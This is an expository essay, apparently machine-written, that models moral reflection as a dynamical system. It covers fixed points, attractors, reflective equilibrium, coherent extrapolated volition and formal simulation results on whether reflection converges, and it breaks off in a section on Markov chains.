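# Moral reflection as a dynamical system: fixed points, attractors and universality

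## Moral reflection described as repeated updating

Moral reflection means thinking through what one values and what one ought to value. People test principles against cases, listen to arguments, and give up one of two convictions when they notice that they clash. They do this alone and with others, and whole societies do it over centuries. Each round of thinking starts from the views that the previous round left behind. If a person or a civilization continued this for a very long time, would the values it reached depend on where it began?

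Dynamical systems theory studies processes of this kind, in which the same rule is applied to a state again and again. It defines exactly what it means for states to settle down, drift apart or stop depending on their past. These definitions let us ask the question about values precisely, but the answer depends on how people in fact revise their views.

### How a judgment and a principle change each other

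Suppose Ruth believes that people should always keep their promises. On her way to a lunch she promised a friend, she finds a cyclist lying hurt in the road. She stays until the ambulance comes, misses the lunch, and is sure she did the right thing. But she did wrong by her own principle. She trusts her judgment about this case more than the principle, so she revises the principle: people should keep their promises unless breaking one prevents a much greater harm.

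A week later she remembers promising her small son a trip to the zoo and then cancelling it because she was tired. At the time this seemed fine, since children forget. Her new principle allows an exception for serious harm but not for tiredness. She looks for a reason to add one for tiredness and finds none she would accept in her son's place, so she gives up her judgment that cancelling was fine and now thinks she wronged him.

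The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same two-way adjustment in logic to explain how rules of deduction are justified. "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept", he wrote, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls made the method famous in moral philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which particular moral judgments and general principles fit each other after mutual adjustment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgments, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also wanted them to weigh every plausible principle and every relevant argument,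 though he doubted that anyone could finish doing so.

Goodman and Rawls described what must fit together at the end of reflection but left fairly open how to get there. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four ways to respond when a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case: ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, change the principle, or allow a looser fit between the principle and its cases. Ruth could have decided that promises must be kept, regretted stopping for the cyclist, and still have followed the method correctly.

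### The state and the update rule

Write x(t) for Ruth's state of values at step t, meaning everything that she values at that moment. One step of reflection takes this state, together with any new argument or experience, to the next state:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), input(t))

F is the update rule, and the encounter with the cyclist is an input. The state contains Ruth's particular judgments, her principles, and how firmly she holds each. It includes firmness because that determined which one changed. A step can stand for a single argument or a year of thinking.

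The state also contains her meta-level values, her preferences about how her values should change. Wei Dai's post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* gives some unflattering examples: a lack of interest in arguments against one's own moral beliefs, giving social status to people who are morally certain, and the preference of many powerful people for advisers who reinforce what they already think. Suppose that Ruth has a sister who agrees with her about every promise but regards doubt about a moral rule as weakness. The sister stops for the same cyclist and feels guilty about the lunch, but keeps her principle unchanged. The two women differ only in their meta-level values, and after one step they hold different principles.

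Meta-level values let the state alter the rule that will act on it next. If the sister reads a book that persuades her to take doubts seriously, her reflection runs differently from then on. This may seem to spoil the equation, in which F is a single function. To see that it doesn't, split the state into ordinary values v and meta-level values m:

v(t+1) = G(v(t), m(t), input(t))
m(t+1) = H(v(t), m(t), input(t))

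If we track only v, the rule keeps changing because m keeps changing. The rule for the pair (v, m) stays the same, and F is G and H taken together. Memory can be included in the same way. If a book Ruth read ten years ago still affects her next step, then her memory of it belongs in the state. This flexibility lets the equation describe almost any process, so it gives no predictions until someone specifies F.

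### A toy map

A single number is enough to define the main terms. Let x be a person's leaning on one moral question, where 1 stands for full endorsement, −1 for full rejection and 0 for no leaning at all. Leave out inputs, and let each round of thought turn x into

x' = x + x(1 − x²)/2

The added term has the same sign as x between −1 and 1, so reflection strengthens whatever leaning the person already has. The term is zero once she reaches full conviction. The formula was invented to help with definitions and is not based on data about real people.

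A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Here that means x' = x, which requires x(1 − x²) = 0, and so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. Three different starts develop as follows:

| Step | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.2 | Start at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.431 | −0.223 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.798 | −0.475 |
| 6 | 0.845 | 0.995 | −0.845 |
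| 8 | 0.998 | 1.000 | −0.998 |

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby starting points move towards. Both 1 and −1 are attractors. The state 0 is a fixed point but not an attractor, because each step multiplies a small x by about 1.5. A start of 0.000001 passes 0.1 in fewer than thirty steps and then goes on to 1. Anyone with even the faintest leaning therefore ends up convinced, and only someone with exactly no leaning stays undecided.

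An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Between −1 and 1, positive starting points lie in the basin of 1 and negative ones in the basin of −1, with the border at 0. Farther out, this pattern does not always hold. A start of 2 overshoots and lands on −1 in a single step, although 2 is nearer to 1.

An end state is the state in which the process settles, if it settles. A process that starts at 3 has no end state, because it goes to −9, then to 351, and the swings keep growing. Some attractors don't provide an end state either. Suppose a person switches forever between two verdicts on a hard case, and everyone who starts with slightly different views ends up switching between the same two verdicts. The pair of verdicts is an attractor, but nobody in its basin settles on either one.

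When updating also depends on new inputs, a fixed point has to be defined relative to the inputs that leave it unchanged. Philosophers distinguish a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person only tidies up her initial judgments, from a wide one, which she reaches after considering rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields. In the present terms, F leaves a narrow equilibrium unchanged as long as little new comes in, and leaves an ideal wide equilibrium unchanged whatever argument arrives. Rawls used the phrase "provisional fixed points" differently, for single convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, that a person holds steady while she adjusts the rest and may still revise one day. Each of these convictions is part of a state, whereas a fixed point of F is a whole state.

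### Idealized values and coherent extrapolated volition

A person's idealized values are what she would value after reflecting under specified good conditions, such as full information, sound reasoning and plenty of time. Some philosophers hold that these values determine what is worth pursuing for her, rather than her present wants. The phrase "what she would value" refers to something definite only if her reflection would eventually settle on some values, and would settle on much the same ones each time we imagined it.

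The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is his proposal that an AI act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further in one another's company, to the extent that those wishes agree. His simplest illustration is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is for box B. Working out Fred's volition requires one missing fact, but working out what billions of people would want after they had grown wiser would require following a long chain of changes. The AI could act only where that chain led to a definite result.

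Yudkowsky saw that the chain has to be a repeated update. To extrapolate people toward greater wisdom, the AI needs a definition of wisdom, and asking the wiser people for one would be circular because they don't exist yet. He proposed starting with the definition that people would choose now if they knew more and thought faster, extrapolating them by that definition, asking the resulting people for a better one, and repeating the procedure until it can "iterate into a steady state", which is a fixed point.

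Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the extrapolation procedure itself. Programmers would write a first version, and the extrapolated wishes of humanity could then replace it with a better one. Different first versions, he wrote, "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or they may all arrive at essentially the same endpoint. He did not claim to know which would happen, and different endpoints did not trouble him much so long as the one reached was a good place to live. CEV therefore only partly depends on reaching a definite endpoint. Where extrapolation leads to many different outcomes, the AI should leave the options open. Yudkowsky also allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

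Wei Dai later used the idea of basins of attraction to ask whether people who start with distorted values would still move towards their true ones.

### Settling, agreeing, forgetting and authority

Writers on these subjects often treat four separate questions as one: whether reflection settles, whether it settles in one place, whether its starting point stops mattering, and whether the place it settles has any authority. The word "convergence" contributes to this, since it can mean that one person's views stop changing or that many people's views come to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter call these intrapersonal and interpersonal convergence, and point out that each person in a group can reach a stable view without the group reaching a shared one.

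Mutual adjustment does not guarantee that even one person's views will settle. She may go back and forth between two ways of fitting her principles to her cases. Yudkowsky calls a related problem "muddle", and his example is someone who would not want a banana if she got one and would complain if she didn't. Treated as an update rule, this alternates between wanting and not wanting, so it has no fixed point. A person's views may also drift slowly. The philosopher David Copp objected to reflective equilibrium that a person can change her mind while all the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard by which she justifies her views changes too.

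Always settling in the same place is a stronger condition than always settling. On the toy map, every starting point between −1 and 1 settles, but there are two attractors. The same can happen within one person, because her principles and judgments may fit together in several combinations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that both her initial judgments and the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. He set the issue aside.

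If every starting point leads to the same end state, the end state carries no trace of the start. The converse is false, because the start can stop mattering even when there are many possible end states. Suppose people's views depended entirely on the last book they had read. Two people with opposite opinions who read the same books would end in agreement, so their starting points would not matter, but there would be as many possible end states as persuasive last books. Some information about the start can also last while the rest is lost. On the toy map, starts of 0.1 and 0.2 first move apart, to a gap of about 0.32 after four steps, and then become indistinguishable, but the sign of the start is never lost.

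Baumgaertner and Lassiter add the case of two people who start with the same principle and the same intuitions. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, one person ignores the intuition and the other changes the principle. In their computer simulations, the resulting difference often persisted, even among agents with a great deal in common. They take this as evidence against the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who had attributed disagreement between equilibria to different starting points. Since the simulated agents were simple and did not talk to one another, the result tells us more about what the method permits than about how often real people end up disagreeing.

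Facts about the dynamics don't settle the question of authority. The factor 1/2 in the toy map can be replaced by a number r that represents the person's willingness to revise her view. If she sets r to zero, every state becomes a fixed point and she is settled wherever she happens to be, but hardly anyone would say that she has thereby found her idealized values. Good conditions of reflection exclude this kind of stability, but a harder objection remains. Richard Brandt objected that the fact that people hold their initial moral beliefs firmly gives no reason to think those beliefs credible. Later critics imagined someone who starts out convinced that morality requires killing at random and who might keep that conviction through every adjustment. Defenders reply that such a person resembles a scientist with an immovable commitment to creationism, whose conclusions are bad even though she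 follows scientific procedure.

T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, accepts that a person can search for it conscientiously and still not be justified in the principles she reaches. He also thinks that if two people reach conflicting equilibria and neither has made worse decisions than the other, they may both be justified. On his view, then, uniqueness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an end state to have authority.

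How much authority the end state of reflection needs depends on what it is used for. Yudkowsky wrote that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "has no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He wanted a starting procedure that did not put the programmers' own morality in charge, and a reasonable end state was enough for that purpose. A philosopher who holds that idealized values make things valuable needs the end state to have much more authority, because on that theory, if a person's reflection could end in two places, there is no single answer to what is valuable for her.

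## Fixed points in a formal model of reflective equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) made the update rule F exact enough for a computer to follow. The rule governs the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles that Goodman and Rawls had described informally. They proved that it always leads to a fixed point, and philosophers have since used it to test how often people with different starting views would reach the same fixed point.

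### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic as a list of sentences, called the sentence pool, that includes the negation of each of its sentences. The pool never changes, so the model leaves out the discovery of new cases or principles during reflection. A list of deductively valid arguments records which sentences follow from which others.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

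- s1: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- s2: A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a heavy man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

Sentence s4 implies s1, s3 and not-s2. It follows that anyone who accepts s2 has to reject s4.

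The simulated person, or agent, has a state of values with two parts, her commitments and her theory. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and she never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still be inconsistent given the arguments, as they are if she accepts both s2 and s4. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles, and it has to be consistent given all the arguments. The content of a theory is everything that follows from it, so the theory {s4} has the content {s1, not-s2, s3, s4}.

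This state is simpler than Ruth's in the promise example because it leaves out how firmly the agent holds each commitment. Beisbart and colleagues say firmness would be easy to add and that they omitted it to keep the number of adjustable quantities low.

### The score that guides revision

The agent revises her views so as to raise a score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function:

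Z = αA · A + αS · S + αF · F

A, S and F are numbers between 0 and 1, and the three α's are weights that add up to 1.

Account, A, is the degree to which the theory's content matches the agent's commitments. The pool has N sentences, not counting negations. Each sentence adds one point to a total D if the agent has a commitment on it that her theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 points if the theory implies something about it but she has no view. Then A = 1 − (D/N)².

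F stands for faithfulness to the commitments she started with. The formula is the same, but D now counts the initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, and new commitments don't add to D.

S stands for systematicity, which is high when a theory has few principles relative to its content. A theory with p principles and c sentences in its content gets S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², so a theory with a single principle gets 1.

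Because of the squares, a second mismatch lowers account more than the first. In a pool of seven sentences, one commitment that the theory does not imply lowers account by 1/49, and a second lowers it by a further 3/49.

The weights act as the agent's meta-level values. They determine how much she cares about simple principles and how much about her initial beliefs, and they don't change during the process. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, a charge that Freivogel (2024) took up separately in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*. Beisbart and colleagues reply that in their model this depends on the weight given to faithfulness. That weight can't sensibly be zero, because then any consistent principle together with everything it implies would get a perfect score, whatever the agent initially believed.

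### The trolley example worked through

Reflection begins with a set of initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. The agent then alternates between revising her theory and revising her commitments, holding the other fixed each time. When she revises her theory, she adopts the one with the highest Z among all consistent theories. When she revises her commitments, she adopts the set with the highest Z among all permissible sets. If several options tie, she keeps her present one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither revision changes anything.

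Suppose Ruth starts with {s1, s2, s3}. She thinks that the judge must not frame the innocent person, that the bystander at the switch may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push the man off the bridge. Following Freivogel, let the weights be 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas give these scores for the states that matter most:

| Commitments | Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
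|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| s1, s2, s3 | s4 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| s1, s2, s3, s4 | s4 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| s1, not-s2, s3, s4 | s4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Ruth could make a principle out of each of her three judgments. That theory would fit her commitments almost perfectly, but it needs three principles to cover four sentences. The single principle s4 contradicts her view of the bystander but still scores higher, so she adopts it.

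She now holds s4 fixed and reconsiders her commitments. She could accept s4 and go on thinking that the bystander may divert the trolley, which gives the third row. Reversing that judgment is slightly better, because she loses a little faithfulness and gains a perfect fit. She ends with {s1, not-s2, s3, s4}, so she now thinks the bystander must let the five die. Neither kind of revision changes anything after that.

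Her sister starts from the same three judgments but cares less about simplicity and more about her original views. Her weights are 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness, which Freivogel also used in simulations. With these weights, taking her three judgments as principles scores 0.972 and adopting s4 scores 0.951, so she adopts the judgments. She then notices that they imply not-s4, adds it to her commitments and stops at a score of 0.975. The sisters now disagree about the bystander and about the general principle, although they started with the same judgments and both followed the rule.

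### Why this process always stops, and which ones would not

An agent can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view, so a pool of N sentences allows 3^N sets of commitments. The trolley example allows 81 sets, and a pool of seven sentences allows 2,187. The number of theories is also finite, so there are finitely many pairs of a commitment set and a theory.

At each revision, the agent compares her present state with every alternative open to her at that step, and she keeps it unless an alternative scores strictly higher. Her score therefore rises whenever her state changes, so she can never return to a state she has left. If the number of states is finite, the process must end.

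The proof works for any score on a finite set of states, so it uses nothing specific to morality, or even to account, systematicity and faithfulness. But it depends on the rule for ties. If the agent picked at random among equally good theories every time, and two of them stayed tied, she would keep switching between them forever.

An agent could also cycle if she had no single score. Suppose Ruth judges principles by the case troubling her at the moment. When she thinks about broken promises, principle P looks better than Q. When she thinks about lies, Q looks better than R, and when she thinks about theft, R looks better than P. If she starts with Q and thinks about promises, theft, lies and then promises again, she moves from Q to P to R to Q and back to P. Each step is an improvement by the standard she is applying at the time, but no single score can rise at every step. The same thing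 can happen if an agent's weights change as her views do, because a step that raises the score under her current weights may lower it under her earlier ones. The guarantee thus covers agents whose meta-level values do not change.

A score can rise forever without repeating if there are infinitely many states, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The model prevents this because its fixed pool of sentences allows only finitely many states. Real reflection has no fixed pool, since people keep inventing cases and principles. The model's fixed point is stable only relative to the sentences and arguments in the pool. It would be an ideal wide equilibrium only if the pool already contained every relevant sentence and argument.

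### Stopping short of the best state

Beisbart and colleagues call a state a global optimum if no other pair of commitments and theory has a higher score, given the agent's starting commitments and her weights. They call a global optimum a full equilibrium if its theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Ruth and her sister both end in full equilibria.

A fixed point may fall short of both, because the agent changes her theory and her commitments one at a time. Suppose that Ruth, having settled on s4, comes to care about her original judgments as much as her sister does. By her new weights, her present state scores 0.9725 and her sister's scores 0.975. But Ruth stays where she is, because s4 is the best theory for her present commitments and those commitments are the best match for s4. If she had had these weights from the start, she would have ended up agreeing with her sister.

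A single starting point can also have more than one global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues show this with a pool of seven sentences, two of which serve as rival principles. Call the rivals P and Q, and the others a to e. P implies a, b, c and not-d, and Q implies c, d, e and not-b. An agent starts with the commitments a, b, c, d and e, each of which follows from P or from Q, although P and Q contradict each other. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the run goes like this:

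1. She looks for a theory. {Q, a} and {P, e} tie for the best score, and she happens to pick {Q, a}.
2. She brings her commitments into line with this theory, which means rejecting b and P and accepting Q.
3. She finds that dropping a from her principles now gains more simplicity than it loses in fit, so her theory becomes {Q}.
4. She drops a from her commitments as well, since nothing in her theory supports it any more, and then nothing further changes.

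If the random choice had gone the other way, she would have ended with P, accepting b and rejecting d. Both end states are full equilibria with equal scores. A small change in her initial commitments breaks the tie. If she had started out rejecting d, she would have ended with P every time. Two other starting points that Beisbart and colleagues tried also lead to P. In one of them, the initial commitments include Q and are therefore inconsistent, and the agent gives up Q.

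Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points with the same seven sentences. It reached a global optimum in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they instead kept the four worked cases and varied the weights at random, the shares were 88% and 65%.

### Freivogel's test of the no-convergence objection

Since the first replies to Rawls, critics have objected that people who start from different views may reach different equilibria. Peter Singer made the point in 1974. Kelly and McGrath later argued that reflective equilibrium is therefore too weak to justify anyone's views, and Sem de Maagt warned of a relativism in which there might be as many equilibria as starting points. Others trace the divergence to the order in which people make their adjustments. In this model, that order matters only when there are ties. Freivogel wanted to replace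 the speculation on both sides with data.

He generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences, their negations and between five and eight arguments. The sentences were letters with no content, and what followed from what was random. For each structure he drew two random sets of initial commitments, which gave 26,000 starting points, and whenever options tied he followed each of them. He used the weights from Ruth's example throughout because a search had shown that they often led to full equilibria.

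Freivogel counted only full equilibria, reasoning that a critic should have to show that the method's best results diverge, since divergence among other results could be explained by the method's failure in those cases. This left 13,621 starting points, just over half. The rest led to states that were not full equilibria, and the figures below don't cover them.

Of the 13,621 starting points, 10,440 (77%) led to a single full equilibrium. The others led to several, depending on how ties were broken.

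Two people reached a single shared equilibrium much less often. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) it was the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for randomly drawn people and expects groups of three or more to agree even less often. He concludes that uniqueness is too much to ask and that reflective equilibrium should allow several justified views on one topic.

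He also tried a looser standard, on which two people's commitments are compatible if one could accept all of them together without contradiction, given the arguments. One person can then hold views on matters about which the other has none. Among the pairs in which both people reached at least one full equilibrium, 7% had compatible commitments at the start and 31% at the end. Through reflection, 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible, and 27% of the initially incompatible pairs became compatible.

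This rise overstates how far reflection brought people together. The random starting commitments could contain hidden contradictions, and a person who contradicts herself is automatically incompatible with everyone. No one contradicts herself in a full equilibrium, so part of the rise comes from people removing contradictions from their own views without moving toward each other's.

Freivogel found a smaller effect with a finer measure, which scores the similarity of two sets of commitments between 0 and 1 and penalizes an outright contradiction more than a question on which only one person has a view. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. People who started out more alike also tended to finish more alike, so the process kept a good deal of information about the start. If the update rule were a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least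 a fixed factor, those differences would eventually have vanished.

### How many end states there are

To find out how the whole space of starting points divides up, which the pairs don't show, Freivogel took 30 further structures and ran the process from every non-empty set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each structure. The median number of starting points that reached a full equilibrium was 870 per structure, and the median number of different equilibria they reached was only 22. De Maagt's worry that there are as many equilibria as starting points is clearly wrong for this model.

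The end states have basins of attraction of very different sizes. In one structure that Freivogel describes, 1,143 starting points led to 22 end states, an average of more than 50 each, but half of the end states had basins of 23 or fewer. The basins also overlap, unlike those on the toy map, because ties can lead from one starting point to several end states.

The end states are few, but they have little in common. In all 30 structures, every sentence in the pool appeared in some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. People who reflected successfully could therefore reach opposite answers to any question in the pool. Freivogel found that ties almost never produced this much variety from a single starting point. Only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to end states that together included every sentence and its negation.

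Freivogel responds to the remaining disagreement by saying that people who learn that others have reached opposite equilibria should treat this as a reason to reconsider, which would lead to more reflection. This may be good advice, but his simulations can't show whether it works, because the agents never learn what the others think. Talking might bring them to a consensus or divide them into opposed camps, and he leaves the question open.

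The number of end states depends heavily on the weights. The table gives the five combinations that Freivogel tried. The last two columns show how many pairs of people had compatible commitments before and after reflection.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Median number of end states | Pairs with the same end state | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 16 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
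| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 22 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 32 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 33 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 55 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

The model has 16 end states when systematicity, the preference for simple theories, gets a lot of weight. It has 55 when most of the weight goes to the fit between principles and judgments and to faithfulness to initial opinions. Systematicity seems to affect the number of end states more than faithfulness does. The two weightings that give systematicity 0.20 have almost the same number, although one puts two and a half times as much weight on faithfulness as the other. Freivogel thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have overlooked systematicity, because they treat the method as a matter of making principles and judgments fit and forget that its defenders also ask for principles that are few and far-reaching.

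A small pool of sentences probably exaggerates the narrowing, though. Seven sentences and their negations allow only 14 theories with a single principle, so an agent who strongly prefers one principle to two has few theories to choose from, and 16 end states is close to 14. The formula for systematicity also penalizes extra principles less as theories cover more sentences. Three principles that cover four sentences get 0.75, but three that cover 25 sentences get 0.994, almost as much as a single principle. So in a large pool, the same weight on systematicity might limit the number of end states much less.

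### Other versions of the rule

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, changed two features of the original rule to test how much the model's results depend on them. One was the square in the formulas for account, systematicity and faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues had not justified. Freivogel and Cacean replaced 1 − x² with 1 − x, so that each mismatch lowers the score by the same amount.

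The other was how the agent searches. In the original model she surveys every possible theory or set of commitments at each step. No human does this, and Goodman had described a gradual process. In the new versions she can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time, for example by rejecting one she used to accept.

Combining the two changes gives four versions. Freivogel and Cacean ran each of them on 200 random argument structures, with between six and nine sentences plus negations, 20 starting points for each pool size, and 36 combinations of weights, for a total of 576,000 setups. They compared the fixed points with the global optima:

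| Version | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that some run reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, full search (original) | 76% | 49% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 33% |
| Linear, one sentence at a time | 45% | 14% |
| Squared, one sentence at a time | 33% | 27% |

Agents who search step by step get stuck more often. An argument with two premises can require an agent to change two attitudes at once, and an agent who can change only one at a time may find no single change that is an improvement. The problem also got worse as the pool grew from six to nine sentences. So the most realistic versions of the process were the least likely to reach the best available state.

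Even the original version, which found a global optimum 76% of the time, reached only half of the optima. Many starting points have several. In the versions with squares, 62% of the setups had more than one, and the average number rose with the weight on systematicity. When account had a weight of 0.1, it rose from about 2 at a systematicity weight of 0.1 to 27 at 0.8. Freivogel and Cacean point out a flaw in the systematicity measure that probably contributes to this. Every theory with a single principle gets the same perfect score, whether the principle covers half of the topic or only itself, so an agent who cares about little else has no way to choose among them.

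A strong preference for simplicity reduced the number of different endpoints that Freivogel's agents reached, counted across all starting points, but in the larger set of simulations it increased the number of equally good states open to any one agent. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different samples and Freivogel counted only full equilibria that the process reached.

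Freivogel and Cacean also proved a further effect of removing the squares. Suppose an agent's theory contradicts one of her initial commitments. If she gives up the commitment, she loses αF/N in faithfulness, and if she keeps it, she loses αA/N in account. These losses are the same for every such conflict, so she resolves them all in the same way. If account has the greater weight, her best states always fit the theory perfectly. If faithfulness has the greater weight, they always preserve every initial commitment. So if one person gives account slightly more weight than faithfulness and another does the reverse, they will treat their initial commitments quite differently. With the squares, each further concession brings a larger loss than the last, so agents compromise. Nobody has shown which formula is closer to how people weigh account and faithfulness.

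Freivogel and Cacean recommend no version over the others. How well each did depended on the weights, the size of the pool and what one wanted from the model, and they warn against extending their results to larger pools. A reconstruction of Thomson's trolley argument has 25 sentences, so in the original version of the model, an agent revising her commitments on that topic would have to compare about 850 billion possibilities at every step. A reconstruction of the case for a precautionary principle has more than a hundred sentences. Random arguments among a few sentence letters may also differ from moral arguments in ways that affect the outcome, for instance if people's starting views on real topics are much more alike than random ones.

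Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model suggests less agreement. Its agents, who meet cases one at a time instead of having them all at the beginning, rarely reached a shared equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to make reflection easier than it is in life, and they argue that real people reasoning alone would do no better. Freivogel's more hopeful conclusion rests largely on compatibility and similarity, which are easier to achieve than an identical end state. The two models give similar results for identical end states, though Baumgaertner and Lassiter caution against comparing the models directly because they describe reflection differently.

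### Coherent and wrong

A global optimum is the best state by the agent's own score, and the score doesn't measure whether her commitments are true. Suppose again that someone is convinced that morality requires killing at random. Her principle is in the pool, and she starts out accepting it and everything it implies. Account is 1 because her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else, systematicity is 1 because she has one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she hasn't changed her mind. Her score is perfect from the start, so she never revises anything, and she is at a fixed point that is also a global optimum and a full equilibrium.

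Freivogel's results show that this isn't an isolated case. In his structures, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium, and its negation appeared in another. If each sentence stood for a moral question with a right answer, then on every question some agents in full equilibrium would be wrong. Someone who thinks that moral questions lack right answers can avoid this conclusion, but she then needs some other account of what makes one full equilibrium better than another.

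A defender could say that people's considered judgments already have some credibility, and that a process that stays close to them while removing contradictions preserves that credibility. Beisbart and colleagues give this as one reason for including faithfulness. But the model treats a murderer's first convictions the same way as Ruth's, so Brandt's objection to trusting initial beliefs still stands.

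There is also disagreement about whether people are justified in stopping at fixed points that fall short of the best state. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the view that someone is justified if she has followed the right procedure, wherever it led, from the view that the procedure matters only as a way of reaching good states. About a quarter of the fixed points in the original version of the model were not global optima. On the procedural view, people who stopped at these points are as justified as those who reached a global optimum. On the other view, they have made a mistake that they cannot detect, since no single revision open to them would improve their position.

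## When the starting point stops mattering

In the reflective-equilibrium simulations, people who started with different commitments usually finished with different ones. Under other update rules, the outcome doesn't depend on the starting point at all. Mathematicians have found several conditions under which this happens, and for each we can ask whether moral reflection plausibly meets it. We also need to know what determines the outcome in those cases.

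### Rules that shrink every gap

If an update rule is a contraction with factor k below 1, two states a distance d apart are at most k × d apart after one step and at most k² × d apart after two. In 1922 Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated updating converges to it from every starting state. His theorem requires the space of states to be complete, which means roughly that the space has no holes where a sequence of states should converge.

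Each move a person makes is at most k times as long as her last one, with k < 1, so her moves add up to a finite distance and her state converges to some point. The rule leaves that point unchanged. There can't be a second fixed point, because a contraction would have to bring the two closer together, and fixed points don't move.

Let x again be a person's leaning on one moral question, and let m be a view towards which reflection draws everyone, perhaps because the best arguments support it. Each round takes her halfway there:

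x' = 0.5x + 0.5m

The fixed point is m. The gap between two people's views halves every round. If they start 1 apart, after ten rounds they are 1/1024 apart, too close for anyone to tell who started where.

The two people must be moving towards the same m, though. If reflection draws one to 0.8 and the other to 0.2, they end up 0.6 apart, even though neither person's starting point matters any longer.

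Being slow to change one's present view makes no difference in the end. Someone who follows x' = 0.9x + 0.1m needs 66 rounds instead of ten to bring a gap of 1 below 0.001, but she gets there. Loyalty to one's original view is different. Suppose that in every round a person gives a weight of 0.1 to the view she started with, x(0), and otherwise reflects as before:

x' = 0.1x(0) + 0.9(0.5x + 0.5m)

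| Round | Gap without the pull | Gap with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.182 |

She settles where x' = x, which gives x = (2/11)x(0) + (9/11)m. Two people who share m therefore keep 2/11 of their original gap, or about 18%, permanently. A weight of 0.01 on the original view would leave 2% of the gap. If each round of reflection moves people only a tenth of the way towards m instead of half, a weight of 0.1 leaves 53%.

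This doesn't contradict Banach's theorem. For any one person, the rule with the pull is still a contraction, and she settles slightly faster than she would without it. But two people with different original views follow different rules. If we include the memory of x(0) in the state, everyone follows the same rule, but it is no longer a contraction, because the difference between two people's memories never shrinks.

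The faithfulness weight in the reflective-equilibrium model is a pull of this kind, and its drawback is that a person will keep disagreeing with people who had different starting points.

Moral reflection as a whole is probably not a contraction, because a contraction can't have two fixed points and even the toy map had two attractors. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two states of values. Ruth and her sister agreed about every promise and differed only in their attitude to doubt, so whether they started close together depends on how much weight the measure gives that attitude. Reflection more plausibly draws people together within some limited range of views. Their exact starting points within that range would then stop mattering, but whether they started inside it would still matter.

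### Updating with an element of chance

Chance affects how people's views develop, for example through the books they come across. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose Ruth reconsiders each year whether it is wrong to eat meat. If she thinks it is wrong, there is a 10% chance she will have changed her mind a year later. If she thinks it is fine, the chance is 30%.

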